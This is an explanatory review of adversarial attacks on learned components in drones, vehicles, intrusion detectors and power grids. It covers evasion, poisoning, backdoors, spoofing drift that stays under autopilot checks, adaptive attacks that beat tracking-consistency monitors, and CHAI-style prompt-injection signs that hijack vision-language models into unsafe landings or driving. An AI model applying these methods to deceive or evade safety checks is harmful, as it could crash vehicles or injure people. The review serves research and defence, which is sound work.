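# Security threats to AI components in safety-critical systems: drones, ground vehicles, intrusion detection, tactical radios and power grids

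## Where learned components sit and how they are attacked

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or damage property. Examples include cars, drones, power grids and the radio networks that emergency services and armed forces rely on. Many of these systems now contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of rules written by engineers. Such components include neural networks that find pedestrians in camera images, classifiers that flag suspicious network traffic and models that forecast the next day's electricity demand. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on learned components and defences against those attacks.

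Attacks on trained models predate the current wave of AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, traces them back to theoretical work from 1988 and to spam filters in 2004. Interest grew rapidly after 2013, when two research groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks, and the taxonomy reports more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024. Different communities still use different names for the same things, and NIST wrote the taxonomy partly to standardize the terms.

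### From sensor to actuator

In a car with automatic braking, an image sensor in the forward camera turns light from the road into a grid of numbers. The car's internal network carries the numbers to a computer, where a neural network converts them into a list of objects, each with a position, a label and a confidence score. Decision logic, which is ordinary code in some designs and another neural network in others, combines that list with the car's speed and readings from other sensors to decide whether to brake. The brake system, which is the actuator, carries out the command. Other systems have the same chain with different parts. In network intrusion detection, the sensor is a packet recorder, and a firewall or a human analyst may fill the actuator's role.

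An attacker can reach this chain in six places. The first is the physical scene, which is often the easiest to attack because anyone can put a sticker on a road sign without touching any electronics. The second is the sensor. For example, *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) explains that civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, so a stronger false signal can displace the real one. The third is the data link between sensor and model, where an intruder can alter readings that the sensor took correctly. The fourth is the training data, which was collected earlier, perhaps from the internet or from the system's own past operation. Anyone who can write to that source can shape the model. The fifth is the trained model file, which a supplier or an insider can swap. The sixth is the device that runs the model,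 which an attacker may obtain through theft, a crash or an ordinary purchase.

Many attacks on systems that contain AI do not depend on the AI. Most of the threats that Shrestha and colleagues list for drones, from radio jamming to rewritten firmware, would work just as well on a drone with no neural network. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding platform to traditional cybersecurity. That division is sensible for a taxonomy, but an attacker can use both kinds of attack. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that if an attacker has an easier way to reach the goal than making a model mislabel something, research on mislabelling may not address what matters for that system.

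These systems differ from a photo-tagging service, for example, in where the model's output goes. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025) point out in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* that perception feeds planning and control with little or no human oversight, so a perception error can spread and even grow on its way to the actuator. The error can also die out, for example when decision logic waits for several consistent frames and so ignores a single bad one.

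### Five kinds of attack

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a trained model's input so that the model gives a wrong output. The changed input is called an adversarial example. The best-known case is the use of black and white stickers to make a classifier misread a road sign.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data, which makes the resulting model wrong. Detectors in industrial plants often retrain on recent operating data because the plant's normal signals drift over the years. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors while that data is being collected can teach the detector to accept them, as Vassilev and colleagues describe.

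A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In BadNets, the first published example (2017), researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained model then assigned any image with the patch to the class they had picked. An attacker usually needs influence twice, first to plant the behaviour and later to present the trigger, but the backdoor can go undetected in ordinary accuracy tests because they contain no trigger.

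Model extraction means recovering a model, or a close copy, from its outputs or from the device that runs it. Researchers have reconstructed simple neural networks from the electromagnetic emissions of the hardware running them. Extraction is often a first step toward an evasion attack, which the attacker can prepare by studying the copy.

Prompt injection is an attack on models that take text as input, including the vision-language models that choose actions in some robots. Vision-language models accept images and text together and answer in text. The attacker places words in the input that the model follows as an instruction, such as a command on a placard in front of a robot's camera. The weakness comes from the model's design, because instructions and data enter through the same channel.

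Most of these attacks aim to cause a wrong output, though Vassilev and colleagues also include categories for attacks that leak information or deny service. Denial of service includes inputs that only slow a model down, which in a braking system is as serious as a wrong output.

### Evasion as an optimisation

Training a model means choosing its parameters θ, the numbers inside it, so that a loss function comes out small. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the model is on an input x whose correct answer is y. An attacker who attempts evasion leaves θ alone and works on the input. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it, the attacker's problem is

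$$\max_{d \in S} \; L(\theta,\, x + d,\, y)$$

The attacker looks for the permitted change d that makes the model most wrong about x + d. The set S of permitted changes describes what the attacker is able and willing to do. Calling a model "robust" is meaningless without stating S, because a model that withstands every change in one set may fail immediately on changes from another.

An attacker who knows θ can compute the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest, using the same gradient calculation that training software applies to the parameters. The standard method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly takes small steps in that direction and moves the result back into S whenever a step leaves it. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They concluded that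 an attacker who relies on gradients will probably not do much better than this method, but allowed that isolated inputs with higher loss could exist.

Sometimes a random error is of no use to the attacker, who needs one particular wrong answer. For such targeted attacks Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write the quantity to minimise as

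$$f_t(x) = \max_{i \neq t} h_i(x) - h_t(x)$$

Here h_i(x) is the model's score for label i, and t is the label the attacker wants. The formula measures how far the highest score among the other labels exceeds the score for t. The attack works once this difference falls below zero, and a cautious attacker pushes it lower to leave a margin.

On a real road, the attacker alters the scene in front of the camera rather than editing the image's pixels directly. A sticker or printed pattern has to work from many distances and angles, so attackers optimise the average result over a range of simulated viewpoints, a technique called expectation over transformation.

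A more serious gap is that the formula contains only one input, x. Cars and drones operate in a closed loop, where the system's output changes what it senses next. A misread frame may not matter, because a moment later the car has moved and the sign appears at another angle. The error may also compound, as in the FlyTrap study, where a patterned umbrella drew camera-guided drones closer to the person holding it. An attack's success rate on still images is a poor guide to which outcome will occur.

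### What the attacker may change

In research on images, S is usually a small box around the original, within which no pixel may change by more than a fixed amount. The box is convenient for computation and stands in for the idea that a person would not notice the change. Gilmer and colleagues objected that real attackers seldom need their changes to go unnoticed. One of their examples is a person who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to evade an automated copyright filter. The viewers want the attacker to succeed and will tolerate cropping or a thick border, so the fight only has to stay watchable. Gilmer and colleagues set out a scale that runs from changes nobody could detect, through inputs that only have to avoid looking suspicious, to inputs with no constraint at all. A drone that follows people while no operator watches the video sits near the unconstrained end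 of that scale, because its target can wear anything.

Network packets are much harder to alter than image pixels. A packet field may have only a few legal values, and the altered traffic must still carry out the attack. Many detectors also work on features computed from the packets, such as connection duration or bytes per second, and an attacker generally cannot work backwards from a desired set of features to real traffic. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. Changing the traffic can also shift features the attacker did not mean to change. For example, padding a packet to alter its size also alters the byte rate.

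Limits of this kind, which come from the real object under attack, are called problem-space constraints. Pierazzi and colleagues name four: which changes the attacker can make, what the object must still do afterwards, whether it would look plausible to a person inspecting it, and whether the change survives ordinary processing such as filtering. These constraints shrink S but do not necessarily empty it. Using a dataset of 170,000 Android apps, the same researchers automatically produced altered malware that evaded both an established detector and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes per app.

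Their experiments concern software, but the four constraints also apply to radio and power. A radio attacker who wants to disturb someone else's signal transmits a second signal that combines with it in the air. Walls and hills weaken, delay and distort the second signal before it reaches the receiver, in ways the attacker can only estimate, and the transmitter's power limits its strength. An attacker who wants to disguise their own transmission must keep it readable for the intended recipient.

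The power flowing into a grid junction equals the power flowing out, so neighbouring meter readings constrain one another, and a careless change to one meter makes them inconsistent. An attacker therefore has to coordinate changes across the meters they control. Whether a person would notice these changes hardly matters, because the readings are first checked arithmetically for consistency.

### What the attacker knows

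A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, a black-box attacker can only observe what the system does, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks as the right test of the worst case. Results can differ considerably between the two. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack classified 46% of small colour photographs correctly under the strongest white-box attack they tried, and 64% under weaker black-box attacks.

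One black-box approach is to query the model repeatedly and adjust the input according to its outputs. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. This suits an attack on a cloud service, which any paying customer can query. An attacker cannot do this to a car that passes an altered sign once, but could buy the same type of car and experiment on it.

The other approach relies on transfer, which means that an attack built against one model often works against another. The attacker trains a substitute model, builds an attack using full knowledge of its internals, and uses that attack on the real target. Keeping a model secret therefore protects it less than one might expect, especially if the manufacturer started from a public model that the attacker can download.

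The attacker's knowledge of the defence also matters. An attack designed to get past a known defence is called adaptive. Gilmer and colleagues treat this as a question of who moves first. If the attacker moves first, the defender can collect samples of the attack and train a model to catch them. A company that ships a product has moved first, so the attacker then has time to study it.

### Safety and security

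A system is safe if it causes no physical harm, and secure if nobody gains unauthorised influence over it. Either property can fail without the other. For example, fog can hide a pedestrian from a camera without any attacker being involved, and a thief can copy the model out of a stolen drone without injuring anyone. In the systems covered here, a security failure can turn into a safety failure within seconds.

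Safety engineers traditionally argue from fault probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that a camera-based detector and a lidar-based detector each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. Suppose also that the car ignores a pedestrian only after five missed frames in a row. If each frame has an independent one in 100 chance of a miss, that happens once in ten billion five-frame sequences.

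Both calculations fail against an adversary. The 1-in-1,000 figure is an average over ordinary pedestrians in ordinary weather, but an attacker looks for an object that both detectors miss. For that object, the chance of joint failure may be close to one, however well each detector performs on average. Combining frames doesn't solve this, because a sticker that works in the first frame is still there in the fifth. Engineers call a milder version of this problem common-cause failure, as when heavy rain degrades both sensors together. They can measure how often heavy rain occurs, but an attacker's choice of input has no such frequency, and it changes once somebody publishes a better attack.

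Vassilev and colleagues describe the same contrast as one between accuracy (average-case performance) and robustness (worst-case performance). They add that a model tuned only for accuracy usually resists attack poorly, while tuning for resistance may reduce accuracy. More test driving on normal roads gives a better estimate of average performance but hardly tests the worst case. Probability is still useful in a security argument, but mostly for questions about people, such as how likely anyone is to attempt an attack and what access they could get.

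### Four questions for any reported attack

Published attacks come with success rates, often above 90%, and the rates are not comparable with one another. Four questions help to place them.

1. What access does the attacker need? A sticker on a public road and write access to a manufacturer's training data are both "attacks on the model", but very different people could carry them out.

2. Was the test digital, in a laboratory, or on a fielded product? Of the 237 papers in the review by Lopez Pellicer and colleagues, only 79 deal specifically with autonomous systems; the rest are about computer vision in general. Evidence from the field can also look quite unlike the research. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among them, and the attackers had made these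 with simple tricks such as cropping and blurring, with no optimisation at all.

3. What did the whole system do? A wrong label is an intermediate result. The outcome that counts is whether the car failed to stop, the operator acted on a false alarm or the breaker opened.

4. Did the defence face an adaptive attack? Good results against old attacks are weak evidence. Carlini and Wagner got past ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented 13 defences with attacks designed for each one.

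## Drones that steer by camera

Many camera drones can follow a person without a pilot. The user marks someone on a screen, and the drone keeps that person in view at a roughly constant distance while they walk or cycle. Manufacturers sell the feature under names such as Active Track and Dynamic Track, largely to people who want to film themselves. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) report in *FlyTrap* that some police departments in the United States also use it to track people. They describe their work as the first systematic study of the feature's security.

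### How the drone keeps its distance

The learned component is a single-object tracker, a neural network that compares the latest camera frame with a template, which shows the target as it looked when the user selected it. The network returns candidate boxes, each with a position, width, height and confidence score, and the software keeps the box with the highest score. The tracker searches only the area around the previous box, which makes it less likely to switch to a passer-by.

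The controller that uses this box can be simple. It turns or shifts the drone to keep the box in the centre of the image, and flies the drone forward or backward to keep the box at its original size. In the most common design, box size is the controller's only measure of how far away the person is.

A person of height s at distance d appears in the image with height p = fs/d, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Apparent height therefore falls in proportion to distance. Suppose the drone starts at distance d₀, and the tracker then begins to report a box with only a fraction r of the person's true apparent height. The controller flies forward until the reported height is back at its starting value:

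$$r\,\frac{f s}{d} = \frac{f s}{d_0} \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = r\,d_0$$

If the drone starts at 12 m and the tracker reports half the true height, the drone stops at about 6 m, even though the controller is working as designed.

The same equation shows why a crash is much harder to cause. With a fixed r, the drone settles at a fixed distance from the target. To bring it from 12 m to 0.5 m, the tracker would have to report, with high confidence, a box about 4% as tall as the real target. Otherwise r has to keep falling as the drone approaches, so the attack must also work on the closer views that the camera captures only after the attack has begun to draw the drone in.

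### An umbrella that shrinks the target

Xie and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, printed optimised patterns on umbrellas. When the person being followed opens an umbrella and points it at the drone, the tracker locks onto a small part of the pattern and the drone moves closer. The researchers chose to draw the drone in rather than break the track because an operator can reselect a lost target. A drone within reach can be caught in a net or knocked down.

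They built two versions. For the basic one, they searched for a pattern that makes the tracker return a small, confident box. For the progressive one, they simulated the approach by rendering the umbrella at a series of shrinking distances and optimised a single pattern to work at all of them. In recordings of the printed umbrellas, the basic pattern kept the box on the same region as the camera came closer, so r hardly changed, while the progressive pattern made the box cover a smaller and smaller share of the umbrella.

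Before any distance tests, the team scored the patterns on recorded video. A frame counted as a success if the tracker's box was small enough, had high enough confidence and lay entirely inside the umbrella. The score averaged the results over a range of size and confidence thresholds. Across four trackers, the progressive version scored 53.6%. The basic version scored 33.9%, slightly below the 36.0% for the baseline, a plain photograph of the tracked person on the umbrella. With an unfamiliar person in an unfamiliar place, the photograph scored only 12.6%, compared with 34.0% for the progressive pattern.

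These scores are hard to convert into metres, so the tests that measured distance directly are better evidence. Xie and colleagues' score compares areas, but the distance formula uses lengths. A box with half the area has about 71% of the height, which would bring a drone from 12 m to roughly 8.5 m if the umbrella and the person appear equally tall. This is a smaller reduction than the halving that Xie and colleagues suggest for a pattern that succeeds at every size threshold from 0.5 upwards.

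### Carried drones and flown drones

In the white-box tests, the team ran the tracker on a drone they had built. For safety and to make distances easier to measure, an experimenter carried the drone toward the umbrella instead of flying it, stopping when the box returned to its original size. The team repeated this from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 m, with the same person and place as in the training videos.

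The progressive pattern brought the drone to the 0.5 m crash distance every time, against both trackers it was tested on. The basic pattern, tested on four trackers, never brought the drone that close, but it nearly always brought it within 6 m. The study also reports 100% success at 9 m, the assumed range of a net gun, but this is weak evidence that the patterns work, because four of the seven starting points were already at or inside 9 m if they were spaced a metre apart.

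Carrying the drone tests the geometry and the tracker under real light with a real printed umbrella, but it doesn't test the effects of momentum, vibration, control delays or any safety logic that might stop a drone from flying into a person. Seven successes in seven trials is also a small sample, compatible with a true success rate of about two in three even if the trials were independent.

The team then ran black-box tests on three commercial drones, with ten flights each:

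| Drone | Starting distance | Pulled within 9 m | Pulled within 6 m | Crash (within 0.5 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 80% |

An observer walked alongside the flight path and estimated the drone's position from markers on the ground, so the distances are approximate. With ten flights per drone, a 60% success rate could reflect a true rate between about 25% and nearly 90%.

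Xie and colleagues suspect that the Mini 4 Pro checks the tracking result in ways that the two smaller drones don't. The flights can't confirm this, because the starting distances could also explain much of the difference in results. Going from 2 m to 0.5 m requires a box a quarter of the true height, whereas going from 12 m to 0.5 m requires one a twenty-fourth of that height.

The tests provide good evidence that the printed pattern caused the effect. The team repeated the test ten times with a plain black umbrella, and none of the drones reacted. During one attack on the Mini 4 Pro, the remote controller's screen showed DJI's tracking box shrinking onto a small part of the umbrella while the drone descended at 2.5 m/s and moved forward at 5 m/s. In another demonstration, the researchers caught a Mini 4 Pro with a net.

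Only one of the printed patterns, a basic one, worked on the commercial drones. The team had optimised it against MixFormer, a transformer-based tracker, and it happened to look like a small standing person. That resemblance probably explains why it transferred, since any person tracker should respond to a human shape. In tests between the four known trackers, basic patterns scored 13.1% on average against models they were not built for, and this one scored 18.2%. Progressive patterns scored only 4.0%. Their nested structure exploits the details of one network, which makes them effective at close range but stops them from transferring.

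The two main results come from different umbrellas. The pattern that pulled a drone all the way in every time was tested on a known tracker in a hand-carried test, while the one that fooled real products was less reliable. An attacker could try to get both results with one umbrella by buying the target drone model and reverse engineering its tracker, which Xie and colleagues consider feasible but did not do.

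In UC Irvine's (2026) announcement of the work, Xie said that the use of autonomous drones in public or in law enforcement should be reconsidered if it is this easy to seize control of them. The team had reported the weakness to DJI and HoverAir. However, the attack gives only limited control, because the umbrella can only draw a drone toward the person holding it. The experiments covered consumer drones, which typically follow people from within 20 m, though some patterns still worked at 30 to 40 m in offline tests. Skydio's police drones, by contrast, have a 65x zoom camera and can follow a vehicle from as far as 4.8 km. How such a drone would respond to the umbrella is unknown.

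### Checking whether the track makes sense

A tracker's output should look suspicious if the person it is following suddenly appears tiny. Xie and colleagues tested FlyTrap against three defences that check for such inconsistencies, all designed by other researchers for autonomous vehicles. They also adapted the attack to each defence by adding that defence's requirements to the optimisation.

PercepGuard uses a small neural network to classify the tracked object from how its last ten boxes change in shape and position. Any class other than "pedestrian" raises an alarm. The alarm rate was 0.7% in ordinary tracking and 60.7% under the original attack, but only 2.8% under the adaptive version, which keeps the false box in human proportions. The defence examines only the box, which the attacker can strongly influence.

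VOGUES is harder to evade because it runs a separate object detector and a body-pose estimator alongside the tracker, so one pattern has to fool three networks. It raises an alarm if the detector and the tracker disagree about where the person is, or if the sequence of poses looks unnatural. The adaptive attack cut the average detection rate from 88.8% to 52.4%. Xie and colleagues count this as a success for the attack because an ordinary umbrella set off the alarm 66.3% of the time, and a usable defence would have to tolerate umbrellas.

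That argument depends on what the drone does after an alarm. A drone that films cyclists could stop and hover whenever someone hides behind an umbrella, and lose only some footage. A police drone that did the same would give suspects an easy way to escape. The pose-sequence model used in VOGUES was not public, so Xie and colleagues trained a replacement. They also had to adapt a defence meant for tracking many objects to a system that tracks one. The original might therefore do better or worse than the version they tested.

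VisionGuard monitors the vehicle's motion rather than the camera image, and raises an alarm when the vehicle's speed departs from a statistical forecast. In a flight simulator, it failed to detect the FlyTrap attack at any setting, even those that caused false alarms during ordinary tracking. This result is plausible because a drone under this attack moves much as it would if the person were walking away. But the test used only one attack sequence and one normal sequence, each about 13 seconds long and confined to a straight line, which is too little data to estimate a detection rate.

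The adaptive versions lost little effectiveness. Their scores on recorded video fell by about ten percentage points at most, and rose against one tracker. All three defence tests used recorded video or simulation and assumed a white-box attacker. They show that the checks can be beaten in principle, but not whether someone carrying an umbrella could beat them on a product without knowing its internals.

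None of the three defences measures the distance to the person. A second distance estimate would expose the contradiction, because the box implies that the person is still 12 m away while another sensor puts the nearest object at 4 m. Many drones already carry a suitable sensor for avoiding obstacles.

### False obstacles in front of a stereo camera

Lidar and radar are bulky and expensive for small aircraft, so most high-end drones detect obstacles with a stereo camera, which has two lenses a short distance apart. Software finds the same point in the left and right images and measures how far its position differs between them. This difference is called the disparity. The distance z follows from

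$$z = \frac{f\,b}{\text{disparity}}$$

where b is the spacing between the lenses. Near objects have a large disparity and distant objects a small one. The difficult part is the matching, for which newer systems use neural networks. If the software matches two points that do not belong to the same object, the formula returns a distance to something that isn't there.

In *DoubleStar*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021) aimed two lights at a drone to cause false matches between its left and right camera images. One light looked brighter to the left camera and the other to the right, and the software took the two bright spots for a single object. Lens flare, caused by reflections inside the lenses, produced a second kind of false match. The attacker did not need to know anything about the software. In offline tests, both conventional and learned software had this weakness. Images of the light beams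 fooled two conventional matching algorithms and three neural ones, although one neural network smoothed away the false object that lens flare had produced.

The target in the outdoor tests was a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2, which takes avoiding action when it detects an obstacle closer than 6 m. At night, the lights caused false distance readings from up to 15 m away, and the false obstacle appeared close enough to trigger avoidance from up to 13 m. In daylight, the range dropped to 7 or 8 m.

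The researchers made the flying drone brake and hover while the pilot was still pushing the stick forward. Obstacle avoidance overrides the pilot for safety, so the attacker's signal also overrides the pilot. When the drone was tracking a person, a false obstacle made it drift off course, and moving the lights from side to side made it shake.

The flights took place at about 1 m/s and 2 to 3 m above the ground. Zhou and colleagues report that the attack could fail at higher speeds, at greater heights or in ambient light above 4,000 lux. An overcast day can be that bright, and direct sun is many times brighter. They also claim fine-grained control over a drone's path, but they base this on a simulation in which they inserted false distances directly into the software, without using any lights. The physical tests suggest only that someone nearby can stop a slow, low-flying drone or push it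 off course, most easily after dark.

Several countermeasures did poorly. Polarising filters did not remove the injected light, and a lens hood blocks only some of the flare and narrows the camera's view. The researchers also tried an Intel depth camera, which combines stereo vision with a projected infrared pattern. The false obstacle still appeared every time, probably because the lights washed out the pattern. They suggest checking for over-saturated pixels. They also expect that the attack could fail against a system that also uses lidar or radar, but they did not test this.

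Adding a sensor helps only if the software has a good rule for handling disagreements between sensors. If the drone stops whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker can stop it by fooling just one. If it stops only when both agree, an attacker who can hide an object from one sensor can cause a collision. Most designers would choose the first rule, which DoubleStar exploits.

Hiding a real obstacle is the more dangerous attack, and the evidence for it comes from cameras that were not on drones. *DepthVanish* (2025) describes a printed patch that corrupts the output of neural stereo matching in physical tests, where an earlier patch had failed. Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) attacked systems that estimate depth from a single camera. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, they made parts of objects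 disappear from the depth estimate by projecting light onto them, and they tested each candidate pattern on the real object instead of relying on simulation. Most other physical attacks on single-camera depth estimation place patches or textures in road scenes, according to *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), which adds the possibility of ordinary-looking damage to the lens. These results may not apply to drones, which see objects from more angles than cars do and can change height to avoid them.

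### False satellite positions

Away from obstacles, a drone usually finds its position by satellite. Civilian receivers rely on unencrypted signals and typically use only one frequency, so they cannot check it against a second, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026). Yu, Kolotylo and colleagues (2025) note in *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* that attackers can divert and steal a drone by spoofing, or sending its receiver false signals.

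Spoofing does not depend on AI, but some drones use learned components to choose a route from the reported position. Researchers have proposed using other learned components to detect spoofing.

Autopilots can catch crude spoofing without machine learning. They predict the drone's position from its accelerometers and gyroscopes and reject a satellite fix that is too far from the prediction. But these predictions drift, so the check has to tolerate some disagreement, and an attacker who shifts the false position slowly can stay within that tolerance. For example, a false position that moves sideways by 10 cm every second is 60 m off after ten minutes. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) applies this idea to a drone whose navigation policy was trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error from rewards. Attacks on the policy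 remained feasible even when they were limited to false positions that the autopilot's spoofing check would accept.

A learned detector looks for subtler signs, such as unusual patterns in the received signal or in the drone's motion. *Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors* (2025) includes an experiment on a real quadrotor with a live attack, a harder setting than recorded data. The usual way to build such a detector is to train a classifier on labelled examples of past attacks. *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (2025) identifies the problem with this approach, which is that spoofing methods keep changing and the classifier has only seen the old ones. (GNSS is the general term for GPS and similar systems.)

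The same study proposes monitoring the navigation policy itself. The policy estimates how much future reward each possible action will bring. Slow spoofing may keep every individual sensor reading plausible while changing how these estimates behave over time, so a statistical test runs during the flight to detect the change. The study reports that this gave early warning of slow drift attacks that conventional detectors missed. The method has not yet been shown to work against an attacker who knows about the monitor and looks for a drift that leaves the estimates steady.

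A camera can check a drone's satellite-navigation position without relying on radio. One method, visual odometry, estimates how far the drone has moved by comparing successive frames. It can expose a sudden false jump in position, but its small errors add up over a long flight, so it can miss slow spoofing. Another method compares the camera's view of the ground with stored satellite images of the location the receiver reports. This gives an absolute position, so errors do not accumulate.

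An absolute position reference is especially important for swarms. Drones that fly together can check their satellite positions against the distances they measure between one another. If an attacker shifts every reported position by the same amount, the distances still match and the check misses the attack. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) treats this as a structural blind spot and turns to defences that use an absolute reference. The methods it cites include DeepSIM, which detects spoofing by matching satellite imagery.

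Image matching uses a large area of ground, so it should be difficult to fool with an object the size of an umbrella. But it can fail without an attack, because open water and uniform fields contain little to match, and snow, darkness or new construction can make the ground look different from the stored image. Operators will soon switch off a detector that raises alarms over every snowfield, so its false-alarm rate across seasons and landscapes matters as much as the share of attacks it catches.

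### Drones that home in on an image

Some military drones use image tracking to complete an attack. An operator selects a target in the video, and the software steers the drone toward it even if jamming cuts the radio link. Xie and colleagues cite a *Forbes* report from March 2024 on target-seeking drones in Ukraine.

Decoys are an old response to guided weapons. Yu and colleagues describe reflectors that confused German radar operators in 1943, and list flares, chaff (clouds of reflective strips) and towed decoys among the defences that aircraft carry today. Those devices work against radar and heat-seeking sensors, but a decoy against an image tracker has to be convincing in the camera's image.

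The FlyTrap and DoubleStar results are a poor basis for estimating how well decoys or camouflage would work against a military drone, because neither study tested any of these. FlyTrap exploits a controller that tries to keep its distance from the target, which a drone on its final approach does not do. Shrinking the tracker's box around the target would not change the drone's course much as long as the box stayed centred. A defender would need to move the box off the target or get the operator to select the wrong object.

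How well camouflage and decoys work also depends on the stage of the attack. Camouflage that hides a vehicle from an object detector may do nothing once an operator has locked on by hand, because the tracker's template then shows the camouflaged vehicle. A decoy may fool the operator at long range and become obvious as the image sharpens, though by then the drone may be unable to turn in time. Useful evidence would include how often operators or trackers chose the decoy over a real target, at what distance, and whether the drone could still correct its course. A photograph of a destroyed decoy doesn't show how many others the drones ignored.

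## Drones and vehicles that read text in the scene

A vision-language model can read a sign in its view, whereas an image tracker only matches the sign's shapes and colours. Designers put vision-language models into drones and cars to handle rare situations that engineers wrote no rules for and training data hardly covers. For example, if a drone over a city suddenly has to land, the model can compare two roofs and generate text explaining which one is safer. Ordinary flight software then carries out the choice.

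The same ability exposes the robot to prompt injection by anyone who can put up a sign, because nothing marks the words on it as less authoritative than the operator's. Designers can't make the model ignore signs, because it often has to obey them. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, give the example of a "turn right" sign, which may guide a car around a roadblock or, if an attacker put it there, off a cliff. They call this problem trust boundary confusion.

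### How CHAI chooses a sign

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, studied how well an attacker could exploit this. The name stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI", where embodied means that the AI controls a machine. They presented the work at SaTML 2026, a conference on secure machine learning. They attacked four systems:

- **Emergency landing.** A drone chooses between two roofs, and the attacker puts a sign on the crowded one.
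- **DriveLM.** This driving agent takes images from six cameras, asks a vision-language model a chain of questions about the scene and ends with an action. The attacker wants the car to move while people are crossing.
- **CloudTrack.** This drone tracker searches for an object that the operator describes in words. A detector finds all the cars in view, and a vision-language model decides which one fits the description. The attacker wants the drone to follow a decoy.
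- **A small robotic car.** It runs a variant of DriveLM in a university hallway, where a second robot blocks its path.

The attacker can display a sign but cannot tamper with the vehicle or its software. This is a black-box attack, but its assumptions favor the attacker, who knows the task and the operator's standing instructions to the model and can query the same model beforehand.

The attacker's problem resembles ordinary evasion, except that the permitted changes are readable signs:

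$$\max_{\pi} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(p,\, g(I_i, \pi)) = y_i \,\big]$$

Here π describes the sign, g inserts it into the i-th image I_i, p is the operator's prompt, f is the model and y_i is the answer the attacker wants. The sum counts the images on which the sign works, so the search favours signs that work from many viewpoints.

The search has two stages. First, another language model generates short phrases, receives the results and generates more, until it has a list of about ten. Then an optimiser tries combinations of phrase and colour, concentrating on those that score best.

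Wording mattered more than appearance. In the landing task with GPT-4o, poorly chosen words in optimised colours succeeded 6% of the time, while well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded 26% of the time. Optimising both raised the success rate to 73%. On CloudTrack, well-chosen words in plain colours reached 87%. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* acknowledges that nobody yet knows why colour and layout make a difference.

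### Success rates on simulated scenes and street photographs

The baseline was SceneTAP, an earlier method in which a vision-language model chooses the text and its position for one image, without refining them. The drone images came from simulators. The DriveLM images were real street photographs with signs that the researchers added digitally. They tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model that can run on a vehicle's own computer. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. "New images" are ones the researchers did not use to design the sign.

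| Task and model | No sign | SceneTAP | CHAI | New images, no sign | New images, CHAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, GPT-4o | 0% | 6.3% | 72.8% | 0% | 71.4% |
| Landing, InternVL | 15.5% | 26.5% | 66.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| CloudTrack, GPT-4o | 0% | 77.0% | 92.0% | 0% | 91.0% |
| CloudTrack, InternVL | 14.5% | 42.5% | 92.5% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| DriveLM, GPT-4o | 6.2% | 55.7% | 81.8% | 2.1% | 81.9% |
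| DriveLM, InternVL | 29.4% | 47.7% | 54.7% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

The highest rate reported for CHAI, 95.5% on CloudTrack with GPT-4o, comes from the first version of the paper. The revised introduction still gives that figure, but the revised tables give 92.0% and the conference slides "as high as 92%". A larger revision lowered SceneTAP's score on CloudTrack with InternVL from 82.5% to 42.5%, which widened CHAI's lead there from 10 points to 50.

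The GPT-4o results are strong evidence that the signs caused the errors, because the model almost never made the same mistakes without a sign. The InternVL results on DriveLM are much weaker evidence. On new images, InternVL gave the attacker's answer a third of the time without a sign and about half the time with one, with a reported spread of 15 points around each figure. In a separate test with simulated rain, the attacker's success rate against InternVL rose by about ten points on both drone tasks. Rain is unlikely to make signs more persuasive, so differences of that size may be noise.

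These tests score single answers, but the team also ran the landing task in a closed loop in AirSim, a flight simulator. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. With a sign reading "Safe to land" on a roof strewn with debris, it landed there in 92% of runs. The closed loop probably helps this attack, since the words become easier to read as the drone descends. It made the attack harder for the printed umbrellas that fooled person-following drones, because their patterns had to keep working as the view changed.

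### Printed signs in front of real cameras

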